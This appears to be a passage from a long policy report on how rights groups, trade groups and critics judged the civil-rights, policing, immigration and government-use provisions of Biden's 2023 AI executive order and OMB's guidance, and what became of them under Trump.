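UnidosUS, the country's largest Latino civil-rights organization, described the order more accurately than most, praising Biden for "producing principles and best practices" for patients, students and workers, and for training officials to handle civil-rights violations involving AI. It was especially worried about hiring tools that discriminate by ethnicity, because it expected more than 7 million Latinos to enter the workforce between 2020 and 2030. The Labor Department's guidance addressed that problem only for federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers.

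Cody Venzke, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, said the order "invokes existing civil rights authority" against discriminatory AI, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*. This was a gain for groups that had long argued that discrimination law covers a decision whether a person or a computer makes it, but it also meant that the order could be no stronger than existing law.

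Housing and consumer groups welcomed the order. The National Fair Housing Alliance called it "a bold step" against bias in *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the National Consumer Law Center (2023) called it a much needed first step. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, was the least impressed. Its managing director, Caitlin Seeley George, was glad that Biden had acknowledged the harms but found it hard to call the order much progress "on its own", since everything now depended on the agencies.

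### Redress, and whether to use a system at all

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist known for showing that facial-analysis software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI*, she called the order comprehensive and a step in the right direction. But she thought preventing algorithmic discrimination was only half the task, because people it had already harmed needed redress. She thought systems to track such incidents would help.

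Biden asked for an incident-tracking system only in health care. An HHS program was to include a central repository of cases in which medical AI harmed patients, including through bias. The program was meant to produce recommendations, not compensation. He ordered nothing similar for tenants, job applicants or borrowers.

Nicol Turner Lee, who studies technology and race at Brookings, asked how anyone would identify a civil-rights violation inside an opaque system, who would decide whether it deserved punishment, and what recourse the injured person would have. These questions have to be answered before there can be any redress, because a rejected tenant cannot complain about a pattern of discrimination she cannot see. Turner Lee thought Congress would have to help answer them.

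Better testing could reveal the pattern. Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, had asked for more testing in August by signing Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023). Biden adopted the idea most clearly in the order's provision on lending software, but there he only encouraged two regulators to consider it.

Venzke told CNBC that the order risked skipping the question of whether anyone should use a given system at all, and he wanted systems audited before they went into use. The ACLU had taken the same position in its August letter.

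Testing for bias isn't enough to answer Venzke's question. A screening score might reject equal shares of every group and still count eviction cases against people who won them, and someone has to decide whether landlords should use such records. Most of sections 7 and 8 is about making software fairer, on the assumption that it is already in use. Outside the rules for the government's own AI, Biden came closest to Venzke's position in health care, where HHS had to consider what it would take to assess medical tools before they reached the market.

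UnidosUS supported bans on several practices, including "undisclosed algorithmic decision-making" by government or business. Under such a ban, a rejected tenant would at least have known that software was used to assess her. UnidosUS also wanted regular independent reviews in both the public and private sectors, with public reports on government systems.

All these critics objected to how little the order compelled anyone to do. Mark MacCarthy, also writing for Brookings, called the new requirements for companies outside national security "pretty slim pickings". He thought HHS was an exception because Biden had "mandated" a system for checking medical AI before and after it went on sale, but Biden had only told HHS to develop a strategy and a policy, and to describe the infrastructure such checks would need.

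### How the other camps judged these provisions

Safety advocates said little about housing or hiring. Mowshowitz judged the civil-rights promises in the fact sheet to be "all talk, although that is the first step". He summarized section 7 as telling officials to use their existing powers, enforce existing laws and write reports. He had little sympathy for its aims and called the housing provisions paranoid, but his description of their legal force matches Fight for the Future's, although that group wanted much more.

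He also argued that when software makes a decision, unequal results are easier to demonstrate and people blame the software's user more for them. An investigator can run the same program on thousands of applications and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a human landlord. This could make software easier to police than people, but only if investigators can get access to it, which the order did not provide.

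On health care, Mowshowitz thought HHS's list of topics was so open that it "could result in anything". In *Reactions to the Executive Order* he discussed a stronger objection from Will Manidis, who ran a health-AI company. Manidis thought the health section broadly expanded HHS's authority, which had previously been spread across the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that runs Medicare, and the department's civil-rights office. He expected HHS to struggle. Mowshowitz replied that scattered authority would cause far more trouble. All three bodies are part of HHS, so Biden was asking the secretary to coordinate work within the department, and he gave it no new legal powers.

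NetChoice made a broader version of this complaint in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, where Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" and said Biden was using AI as an excuse to expand presidential power over the economy. Szabo thought the president should have examined how existing rules could apply to AI. This criticism applies poorly to sections 7.3 and 8, in which Biden told HUD to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to screening software and encouraged other regulators to clarify their own rules. When Marketplace put NetChoice's complaint to Buolamwini, she compared it to the car industry's resistance to seatbelts and traffic lights.

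Conservative critics objected to the word "equity". According to the Washington Examiner, Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute wrote that the order would require AI companies to address algorithmic discrimination and would embed critical race theory in "every aspect of AI". Sections 7 and 8 do not require anything of AI companies. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal warned of race-based benefits and prosecutions in which no human made the decision. He was wrong about the benefits provisions, which promoted appeals to human reviewers.

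New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) includes one contributor's complaint that the order uses the word "equity" without defining it. Section 7.2 refers to an earlier Biden order that defines equity as consistent, fair and impartial treatment of everyone, but few people would have looked it up.

The large developers mostly did not mention discrimination in their general statements of support, such as those the White House published. Landlords, employers, lenders and hospitals had more to lose from the civil-rights provisions than the companies that build general-purpose models. Landlords had noticed the order but were calm about it. The National Apartment Association correctly wrote in *White House Announces Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the order "does not constitute immediate policy change".

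### The guidance issued in 2024 and what became of it

The departments largely did what Biden ordered. HUD, HHS, Agriculture and Labor all dated their main documents 29 April 2024, which put Labor six months ahead of schedule. HHS published its strategic plan for AI in health care on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump revoked the order. By the first anniversary, the White House had counted more than 100 actions by federal agencies, though that count does not show whether any landlord or employer behaved differently. In *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*, Bagchi welcomed the agencies' progress on behalf of the Leadership Conference but promised to examine whether the actions were strong enough.

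Revoking the order did not automatically cancel these documents. Three days later, Trump issued a new order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

| Guidance of April 2024 | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Labor, on contractors' hiring | Trump revoked most of its legal basis in January 2025 |
| HUD, on online advertising | HUD withdrew it in September 2025 |
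| HUD, on tenant screening | Absent from HUD's two published lists of withdrawn documents in 2026 |

The Labor Department's guidance was a reminder to federal contractors that they remained responsible for discrimination caused by hiring software from outside vendors. It relied largely on Executive Order 11246, which Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965 to stop contractors from discriminating. Trump revoked Johnson's order on 21 January 2025, but contractors still had to obey the civil-rights laws that cover other employers, as well as separate laws on disabled workers and veterans.

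HUD's advertising guidance had warned that software for targeting ads could hide housing from protected groups, steer them toward predatory products or charge them different amounts. HUD withdrew it on 17 September 2025 but did not give formal public notice until April 2026, in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). HUD justified the withdrawal by citing Trump's orders on deregulation and the principle that the law guarantees equality of opportunity, not of outcome. The notice does not cite his AI policy. The other seven documents it lists did not concern AI, and two of them were about assistance animals. So HUD withdrew the advertising guidance because of a change in fair-housing policy, and might well have done so even if Trump had kept Biden's AI order.

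The tenant-screening guidance is not on that list or among the 13 further documents listed in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026). This doesn't prove that HUD still uses it, because the department's review was continuing. CARH (2025), an association for affordable rural housing, told its members that November that HUD had also rescinded older guidance on arrest and criminal records. Landlords therefore had less federal advice on one of the main grounds for rejecting a tenant.

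The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC, 2026) pointed out that the withdrawn documents had never been binding but had given landlords and advocates a benchmark. Binding rules proved harder to remove. In 2024 HHS finished a rule that requires health providers that receive federal money to look for discrimination in the software they use to support decisions about patients. Six financial regulators, including the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved another that requires mortgage lenders to have controls against discrimination in automated appraisals. Both requirements took effect in 2025, under Trump. Biden's order deserves little credit for them, because the agencies had proposed both rules before he signed it.

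A rejected tenant can still sue. HUD confirmed in its withdrawal notice that the Fair Housing Act gives people two years to do so, whatever happens to the guidance. But federal agencies are less likely to help with a claim about unequal effects, because Trump told them in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December he also targeted state protections with an order that sought to override state and local AI laws. Frazier (2025), in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights*, argued that the December order's attack on disparate-impact liability relied on distorting both the technology and federal law.

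## Police, national security and the government's own use of AI

A president can give direct orders to federal agencies but not to private parties such as landlords. In section 10.1 of the order, Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety, and in section 7.1 he asked the Attorney General for a report on AI in criminal justice. Rights groups valued the minimum practices more than almost anything else in the order, but several were scathing about how little the order did to restrain the police. Many of them made that criticism on 30 October, two days before OMB published its draft guidance.

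### The minimum practices

Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue the guidance. The order listed practices that OMB had to include "where appropriate", such as public consultation, checks on data quality, tests for discrimination, notice that an agency is using AI, and human review of adverse decisions. The practices came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

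OMB's draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), turned this list into detailed duties for two overlapping kinds of AI, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". Agencies had to presume that many listed uses belonged to one or both categories. The safety list included AI that controls dams or power grids. The rights list included facial matching, crime forecasting, license plate readers, social media monitoring, and decisions about sentencing, parole and bail.

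| When | For AI that affects safety or rights | Also required if it affects rights |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Write an impact assessment; test the AI in realistic conditions; have officials who did not develop it review the results | Look for bias and for stand-ins for race or sex; compare performance across demographic groups; use representative data; consult the people affected |
| During use | Monitor the AI and review it at least once a year; reduce new risks; train staff; keep humans accountable for high-risk decisions; describe the AI publicly | Monitor for discrimination; tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them; offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out |

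Agencies had until 1 August 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. Rights groups had asked for much the same rule in August 2023.

The draft also told agencies when not to use an AI system. An agency "should not" use one if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, or if it could not adequately reduce a harmful disparity between groups. It "must" stop using one if the risks exceeded an acceptable level and it had no practicable way to reduce them. OMB let each agency decide what level of risk was acceptable.

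### How the draft would apply to a detention score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk score since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people while they wait for a deportation ruling. In its comments on the draft, the ACLU (2023) cited research that found the score almost always favored detention. It rated people a medium or high risk to public safety 62.1 percent of the time and a medium or high flight risk 94.6 percent of the time, so the flight-risk rating does little to help an officer tell one case from another.

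OMB's draft list of rights-impacting uses included decisions about detention and risk assessments of people who have entered the country. If the score counted as AI, ICE would have had to state the score's purpose and how it would measure success, then test whether the score predicted who would miss a hearing. Officials outside the development team would have reviewed the results. ICE would also have had to compare the score's performance across demographic groups, consult the people affected as far as practicable, and provide human review for anyone who contested the score's effect on them. ICE would have found it hard to defend the score's poor record in such an assessment.

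But the score might not have counted as AI, because OMB excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and many government scores just add up points. The ACLU's example was PATTERN, which the Justice Department uses to inform decisions about programs and release for federal prisoners. Staff can work out the score on paper by adding whole numbers for about a dozen facts about a prisoner, although PATTERN's designers used machine learning to choose the numbers. Idaho's formula for Medicaid benefits turned out to be a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet. It had cut some people's benefits by more than 30 percent, and officials could not explain why.

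The ACLU asked OMB to make clear that its definition of AI covered systems derived from statistical modeling. The request was reasonable because someone detained or denied benefits suffers the same harm however simple the software is. OMB had already written that technical complexity was irrelevant to whether something was AI, but an agency could still argue otherwise by citing OMB's exclusion for rule-based systems.

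### Who could waive the practices

Biden's order required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer. OMB's draft let that officer waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer first had to assess the system's risks and find, in writing, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, but the officer had to reconsider it if circumstances changed significantly.

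The officer could also decide that a system did not affect rights or safety even though its use was on OMB's list. That decision also required a documented risk assessment. In both cases, the agency had to tell OMB within 30 days but did not need its approval. OMB controlled only extensions of the August deadline.

This gave the Chief AI Officer conflicting duties, since the officer also had to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use. A police agency could easily describe notice to suspects as an impediment to critical operations. The ACLU wanted OMB to restrict agencies' discretion to avoid the requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) also covered exemptions in *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), which drew on comments by CDT, EPIC and the Center for American Progress.

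Some of the practices already gave law enforcement flexibility. Agencies could leave sensitive police information out of their public descriptions of AI and delay telling someone under investigation about its use, perhaps until shortly before trial. There are good reasons not to warn a suspect during an investigation, but the ACLU feared that such exceptions would leave the rule with little effect unless OMB stated plainly that its guidance covered police and immigration agencies.

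### National security and intelligence

Section 10.1 of the order does not cover AI used as a component of a "national security system". The term roughly means systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons, and systems that handle classified information. Biden left AI in these systems to a separate national security memorandum, which officials still had to write.

OMB's exemption was wider. It excused all intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, even for tools that were not part of a national security system, and only encouraged them to comply. These agencies include the CIA and the National Security Agency, as well as the intelligence branches of the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The Defense Department had to follow the practices for AI outside its intelligence agencies and national security systems.

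The ACLU argued that OMB did not have to exempt intelligence agencies entirely from the minimum practices, because Biden's order had not excluded those agencies as a whole. Congress had excused them from some duties in the Advancing American AI Act, but the ACLU found nothing in that law that expressly exempted them from the minimum practices. It said OMB could at least have applied the practices to the agencies' ordinary systems. The ACLU also asked that every agency identify the systems it considered national security systems and explain why, so that officials could not use the label to hide ordinary policing or immigration work.

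OMB wrote that other policies already governed AI in national security systems. The ACLU called this "a significant overstatement". It argued that the intelligence agencies' ethics principles were mostly general statements and that the Defense Department's toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary. These agencies were using or developing AI to help decide whom to put on a watchlist and whom to target with lethal weapons. The exemption for national security was the clearest failure to meet the rights groups' August request, which had asked for no such exemption.

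### The "gaping hole" on law enforcement

Fight for the Future saw a "gaping hole" in the order's treatment of law enforcement. The group's Caitlin Seeley George said Biden's main instruction to agencies on police AI was to produce reports, which she called "miles away" from strong rules.

Her description fits section 7.1. Biden gave the Attorney General a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, risk assessment, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to recommend best practices for law enforcement agencies, "including safeguards and appropriate use limits for AI". It could have recommended banning a use of AI, but no police force would have had to comply.

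The rest of section 7.1 was no stronger. The head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had to convene other federal civil-rights officials within 90 days. The Attorney General had to "consider" training state and local prosecutors to handle discrimination by automated systems, and had to review the department's capacity to investigate police who violate people's rights by using AI. Charlton McIlwain, a communication professor at New York University, told New America that the order's "investigative and prosecutorial mandates" gave it some force. But the order did not require anyone to open an investigation or bring a case.

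Section 7.2(a) contains a more specific gap. Biden told agencies to use their civil-rights offices to prevent discrimination by AI in federal programs and benefits, but said this directive "does not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement authorities". At the Department of Homeland Security, for example, it would cover AI that helps distribute disaster aid but not AI that helps agents choose whom to investigate. The exclusion does not cancel the duties in section 10.1, which Biden mentioned separately in the same paragraph.

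Federal police had more to comply with than Fight for the Future's statement suggested. Section 10.1 of the order called for minimum practices for AI that affects rights, and two days later OMB put most of the police tools that worried the group on its draft list of such AI.

The guidance did not cover state and local forces, which do most American policing, even when they bought their tools with federal money. The ACLU pointed out that Justice Department grants pay for facial recognition, license plate readers and predictive policing. Housing authorities have also used federal "crime-fighting grants" for surveillance. In Scott County, Virginia, housing authority cameras scan everyone who walks past to identify people barred from public housing.

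The ACLU suggested that OMB let Chief AI Officers survey these state and local programs and write guidance for them, or name particular programs that had to follow the minimum practices. It argued that Biden had already recognized the need to reach such programs, since the order required the health department to plan for automated systems in benefits that state and local governments run.

### Facial recognition and calls for a ban

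The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the order did not sufficiently address harmful police uses of AI, and gave discriminatory facial recognition as its example. Section 7.1 does not name facial recognition, though the report it requires on police surveillance and forensic analysis would almost certainly have to cover it.

Police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's photograph with a large collection of other faces. Suppose the software wrongly matches a white suspect with one stranger in every 100,000, and a Black suspect with five. A search of a million photographs would return about 10 strangers for the white suspect and 50 for the Black one, and any of them could be wrongly arrested if detectives trust the match. These figures are invented, but NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms made more false matches for people of color. By December 2023, the ACLU had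 counted at least six known cases in which police wrongly arrested and jailed Black people after a faulty match.

Federal agencies also had poor training and rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had begun using facial recognition without requiring staff to be trained in it, and four had no specific policy on civil rights and civil liberties.

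OMB's draft would have required federal agencies to test for the kind of disparity in the example and to train the people who used the results. Some groups thought this was the wrong approach. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, said facial recognition needed "a complete ban" rather than guidelines. In a statement on the day of the signing, S.T.O.P. (2023) called many of the proposals "regulatory theater" and warned that companies and agencies could easily game audits. Cahn also wanted courts to shift the burden of proof to the users of opaque systems, who would have to show that they had not broken the law.

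Fight for the Future wanted to ban automated decisions in identifying suspects, sentencing, parole, probation and pretrial detention, and in hiring and military action. It argued that there was no "best" way to automate decisions with such serious consequences. The digital-rights group Access Now was more favorable to Biden in *White House Executive Order on AI*, but it also asked Congress to ban certain biometric recognition technologies.

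Testing facial recognition software to make it more accurate would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would not address the objection to surveillance, because more accurate software would also make it easier to track everyone who attends a protest. A ban would address that objection, but neither section 7.1 nor OMB's draft prohibited facial recognition, even for tracking protesters.

PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* contrasted Biden's request for reviews with the European Union's plan to ban real-time facial recognition in public. The final EU law bans police from using it this way, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

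### "Efficiency and accuracy"

The ACLU told CNBC it had "deep concerns" about the order's sections on national security and law enforcement. It particularly disliked Biden's instruction that the Attorney General's report identify where AI could "enhance law enforcement efficiency and accuracy".

In the order, that phrase continues "consistent with protections for privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties", and the next instruction calls for safeguards and limits. The Attorney General was therefore supposed to consider rights as well as efficiency. But Biden told him more directly to look for places where AI would help police than for places where police should stop using it. Efficiency can itself be a problem for civil liberties. Following someone for a month once required a team of officers, which limited how many people the police could follow. License plate readers remove much of that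 limit, even when they read every plate correctly.

Cody Venzke's broader complaint was that officials might never ask whether they should use AI for a particular government service at all. That complaint is weaker against OMB's draft, which required agencies to explain why AI suited the task and show that its benefits outweighed its risks before they used AI that affected rights.

### Immigration and the border

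Biden's order did not specifically mention the people whom border agencies watch with AI, so immigrant-rights groups had particular reason to read the guidance closely. The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of AI and Technology in Immigration Enforcement* said that the order mentioned immigrants only where Biden wanted to attract skilled workers, though *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say?* (Williams, 2023) lists one other provision on noncitizens, which concerns recruitment by the Defense Department.

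OMB's draft was much more specific. Its list of rights-impacting uses covered decisions on asylum and immigration status, risk assessments of travelers, facial matching and social media monitoring at the border, electronic location monitoring, and the translation of official messages to people in immigration proceedings. A translation mistake in an asylum case can make a truthful applicant seem inconsistent.

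The list did not satisfy the groups that work with immigrants. Just Futures Law, a legal organization that represents immigrants, led 35 civil-rights, immigrant-rights and racial-justice groups in comments on the draft. The groups called OMB's framework for assessing risk flawed and made nine further recommendations, according to Just Futures Law's *Reining in AI Surveillance*. The ACLU's comments describe AI that immigration agencies already used, including automated surveillance towers that could capture faces and purchased data services that combined jail bookings, social media and phone locations.

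*Automating Deportation* (2024), by the Latino advocacy group Mijente and Just Futures Law, argued that the Department of Homeland Security was adopting AI at an "aggressive pace" despite the danger to immigrants' privacy and civil rights. In a letter published by Access Now, a large coalition then asked the department to cancel or suspend any tool that did not comply with OMB's final guidance by 1 December 2024. It also warned that a future government could use these tools to "supercharge detention and deportation". The EFF, a digital civil-liberties group that signed the letter, said the department's use of AI appeared to violate federal policy.

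The coalition could make this demand because OMB had given agencies specific duties and a deadline. Tenants' groups had no comparable deadline to hold landlords to. The groups most critical of OMB's framework were therefore using it within a year.

### Why many groups valued the guidance

The Center for American Progress (2023), which had helped lead the campaign to make the Blueprint binding, wrote that the draft put the Blueprint's principles into effect for federal AI "within the limits of executive authority". The center had been less positive in September, when it and its allies wrote that OMB guidance alone would not be enough. Biden had since ordered OMB to require minimum practices, so the guidance now rested on a presidential instruction, much as the groups had wanted.

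The ACLU also began its comments with praise, and urged OMB to keep or expand its broad list of rights-impacting uses. In *Unpacking the White House's Executive Order on AI* (2023), New America considered the two categories of AI perhaps the most significant part of the draft, and thought Biden had shown Congress that one policy could protect people's rights and also manage AI as a matter of product safety. Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023), in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, called the order and the memo an important step but wanted Congress to put the protections into law.

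These groups had good reason to prefer the guidance to the order's other civil-rights provisions, because OMB could tell an agency to test its software or stop using it, while HUD could only explain the law to landlords. The guidance still relied heavily on agencies to judge their own systems.

### Government as a customer

Developers had a commercial interest in the same part of the order. Biden told the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, to make AI easier for agencies to buy and to give generative AI priority in security approvals for cloud services. He discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative AI and asked them to give staff access for experiments and routine low-risk work. The board of a federal technology fund had to consider whether to favor AI projects for at least a year.

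IBM, like the cloud companies that had welcomed the order, is a large federal contractor. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the order would help the country move forward.

The minimum practices also applied to AI that agencies bought, so a vendor might have to supply documents and test results before an agency could use its product. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with many corporate supporters, predicted that requirements for government vendors would help give the order a "profound" influence on the private sector (FPF 2023). The rights groups had made much the same argument about federal purchasing in August. However, most of the advice on contracts in OMB's draft was in the form of recommendations, including one that agencies require outside red-teaming of generative AI.

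Beth Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies technology in government, worried that Biden was too cautious. In New America's collection of reactions, she asked whether officials were so focused on risk that they would miss AI's benefits, such as simpler forms and summaries of public comments that nobody has time to read. She preferred Boston's policy, which encouraged public servants to try the tools. Biden's policy was closer to Boston's than she suggested, because it also encouraged experiments and large agencies had to publish plans to remove barriers to AI. Both Noveck and the ACLU were reacting to a policy intended to increase the government's use of AI while restraining its most harmful uses.

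### The final guidance and its replacement

OMB issued the final guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024, the last day of its 150-day deadline. The guidance kept the minimum practices but gave agencies until 1 December to comply. OMB addressed some of the criticism by adding gunshot detection to the list of police uses and telling agencies to recertify their waivers every year and publish summaries of them. But it kept the exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and did not extend the practices to local police forces that receive federal grants. It also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI to systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision, so an agency could argue that a score was only one factor.

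Biden signed the national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. The framework issued with it prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights or making the final decision on anyone's immigration status. It also required risk assessments and testing for other high-impact uses. These rules were far more specific than the general principles the ACLU had criticized a year earlier, but the ACLU still objected that they left national security agencies to police themselves, since the agencies' own officials could grant waivers.

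The Justice Department published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, on 3 December 2024, five weeks after the deadline for sending it to the president. It covered facial recognition, predictive policing, forensic analysis and risk assessment, and recommended safeguards such as testing and human oversight. State and local police did not have to follow its advice, as Fight for the Future had feared. Trump revoked the order seven weeks after the report was published.

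The revocation did not immediately cancel OMB's guidance. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory* reported in April 2025 that the ACLU was defending the guidance's provisions, including those on risk assessment and police facial recognition. The ACLU argued that two acts of Congress required the provisions and that an order from Trump's first term had laid the groundwork for them.

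On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced the guidance with a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It merged the two categories into "high-impact AI" and gave agencies a year to apply a shorter set of minimum practices. OMB kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, and Chief AI Officers could still grant waivers. It dropped the specific duties to check for disparities between demographic groups and to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. People harmed by an agency's use of high-impact AI could still seek human review, but without notice they might not know that AI had been involved.

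## The order's legal force and the laws each group wanted instead

OMB could replace its guidance within eleven weeks of the revocation because most of it depended on Biden's instruction, which the next president had withdrawn. Nearly every group that judged the order in 2023 had said that Congress would also need to act, but they wanted different laws. Several trade groups and free-market critics thought Biden had already gone further than existing law allowed.

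### No new money and no right to sue

Biden could not give the agencies new money. Section 13 of the order made all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without enough staff for a task had to move people from other work or wait for Congress to provide funding. On the day of the signing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked Congress to "adequately fund our federal science agencies", Axios reported. Alondra Nelson, who praised the order, said in FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* that agencies would need scientists, technologists, funding and infrastructure. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center expected agencies to miss deadlines, as they had with earlier instructions on technology. The agencies met most of the main deadlines, probably because writing guidance costs far less than testing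 models or investigating landlords.

Section 13 also ruled out private lawsuits to enforce the order, so a rejected tenant could not have sued under it to make HUD publish its tenant-screening guidance.

CSIS asked how the government would enforce the order and thought enforcement would require the cooperation of large companies. Most provisions required nothing of companies, but the duty to report large training runs was an exception. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully refuses a lawful demand for information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a $125 million training run, but executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

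### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War so that the president could get industry to make what the military needed. The act lets the president, for example, put government orders ahead of other customers' orders or lend money to expand a factory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Biden had flipped the act "on its head" by using it to restrain an industry. He cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general wrote that the order was "not about encouraging the production of anything", and a lawsuit that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, had filed that January. Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, also testified that Biden had imposed new burdens without authorization from Congress.

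At a House hearing two weeks after the signing, Lang (2023) welcomed several parts of the order but, like its opponents, had doubts about the act and questioned using it to make companies disclose information.

The government could reasonably answer that section 705 of the act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey manufacturers, and relied on it again when it proposed its permanent reporting rule in 2024. Critics could reply that surveying an industry's capacity differs from permanently requiring companies to hand over safety-test results. No court had settled the question when Trump revoked the order.

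The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) raised a wider objection, reminding agencies of the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in a 2022 case about power plants. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* noted that the court had blocked two earlier Biden policies as overreach: forgiving $430 billion of student debt and requiring vaccination or testing at private companies.

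Reports from a handful of AI developers are a much smaller matter, but the doctrine would have been a serious obstacle if an agency had tried to turn them into a licensing system. Safety advocates who wanted licensing therefore needed Congress as much as Biden's critics said he did.

### A civil-rights law and a privacy law

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted a civil-rights law that would cover harm to a group even if nobody intended it. People can already bring such claims about housing and hiring, but protection elsewhere is uneven. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could sue over racial discrimination in federally funded programs only if it was intentional. A hospital's software might, for example, underestimate how sick Black patients are because it uses past spending to measure need. A patient who missed out on extra care as a result would have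 a harder case than a rejected tenant, and guidance from Biden could not change that.

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill along these lines, the AI Civil Rights Act, in 2024 and again in December 2025. It would require a risk review before companies use AI in areas such as employment, housing and medicine, and would make them more open about using it. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026).

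Privacy groups wanted Congress to limit the data companies collect. EPIC (2023) praised the order warmly, but its director, Alan Butler, said without a strong privacy law there would be "no meaningful limits" on companies' use of personal data for AI. FPF called bipartisan privacy legislation "the most important precursor" to protecting vulnerable people from AI. Biden agreed that Congress should pass such a law. He could tell agencies to examine the personal data they bought from brokers but couldn't stop the brokers from collecting it.

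The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, also welcomed Biden's call for a privacy law, but such a law had proved hard to pass. Liu recounts that the Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and drafted a law to enforce it in 2015. Companies said the draft would obstruct innovation, while the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Nobody in Congress sponsored the draft. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law by late 2026.

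### Licensing and liability for dangerous models

Biden's order included no licensing or liability rules for developers, although some safety advocates and a few developers had asked for licensing. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft proposed licensing the same month. Biden could not have created a licensing agency with enforcement powers, or a new right to damages, without Congress, so their absence from the order is weak evidence of what he wanted.

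Under liability, unlike licensing, developers can release a model when they choose but must pay for any harm it causes. People injured by a product can already sue under state law, though they usually have to show that the maker was careless or the product was defective. Congress could make developers of the most dangerous models pay regardless of fault, or require them to carry insurance.

A developer worth $10 billion could pay for only a hundredth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Licensing avoids that problem but depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model. In October 2023 NIST had not yet written its guidance on such tests.

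### A trade group that wanted new rules

BSA (2023), a trade group for business software companies, wanted Congress to require organizations that develop or use high-risk AI to assess it systematically for bias. It said that enforcing existing laws was "not enough". Its proposal is surprisingly close to what rights groups had requested. The main difference is that BSA's statement asks organizations to assess their own systems, whereas the rights groups wanted independent assessments and a duty to stop using systems that failed.

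BSA also welcomed Biden's attention to civil-rights law because it would help identify gaps. Its members had commercial reasons to accept a duty to conduct assessments. The duty would let them keep selling hiring and lending software and might reassure customers worried about lawsuits. Even so, BSA asked for a binding rule on discrimination the same day NetChoice complained that too many regulations already applied to AI.

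### Complaints about breadth, deadlines and consultation

The trade groups that criticized the order differed in how strongly they objected. NetChoice rejected Biden's whole approach. The Chamber called the order a step toward a good policy and praised its provisions on skilled workers, coordination and standards. SIIA gave it "top level support" but also listed concerns.

| Complaint | Who made it | What Biden had ordered |
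|---|---|---|
| Officials could shut down any investment in AI | NetChoice | No procedure for closing a company or stopping a model |
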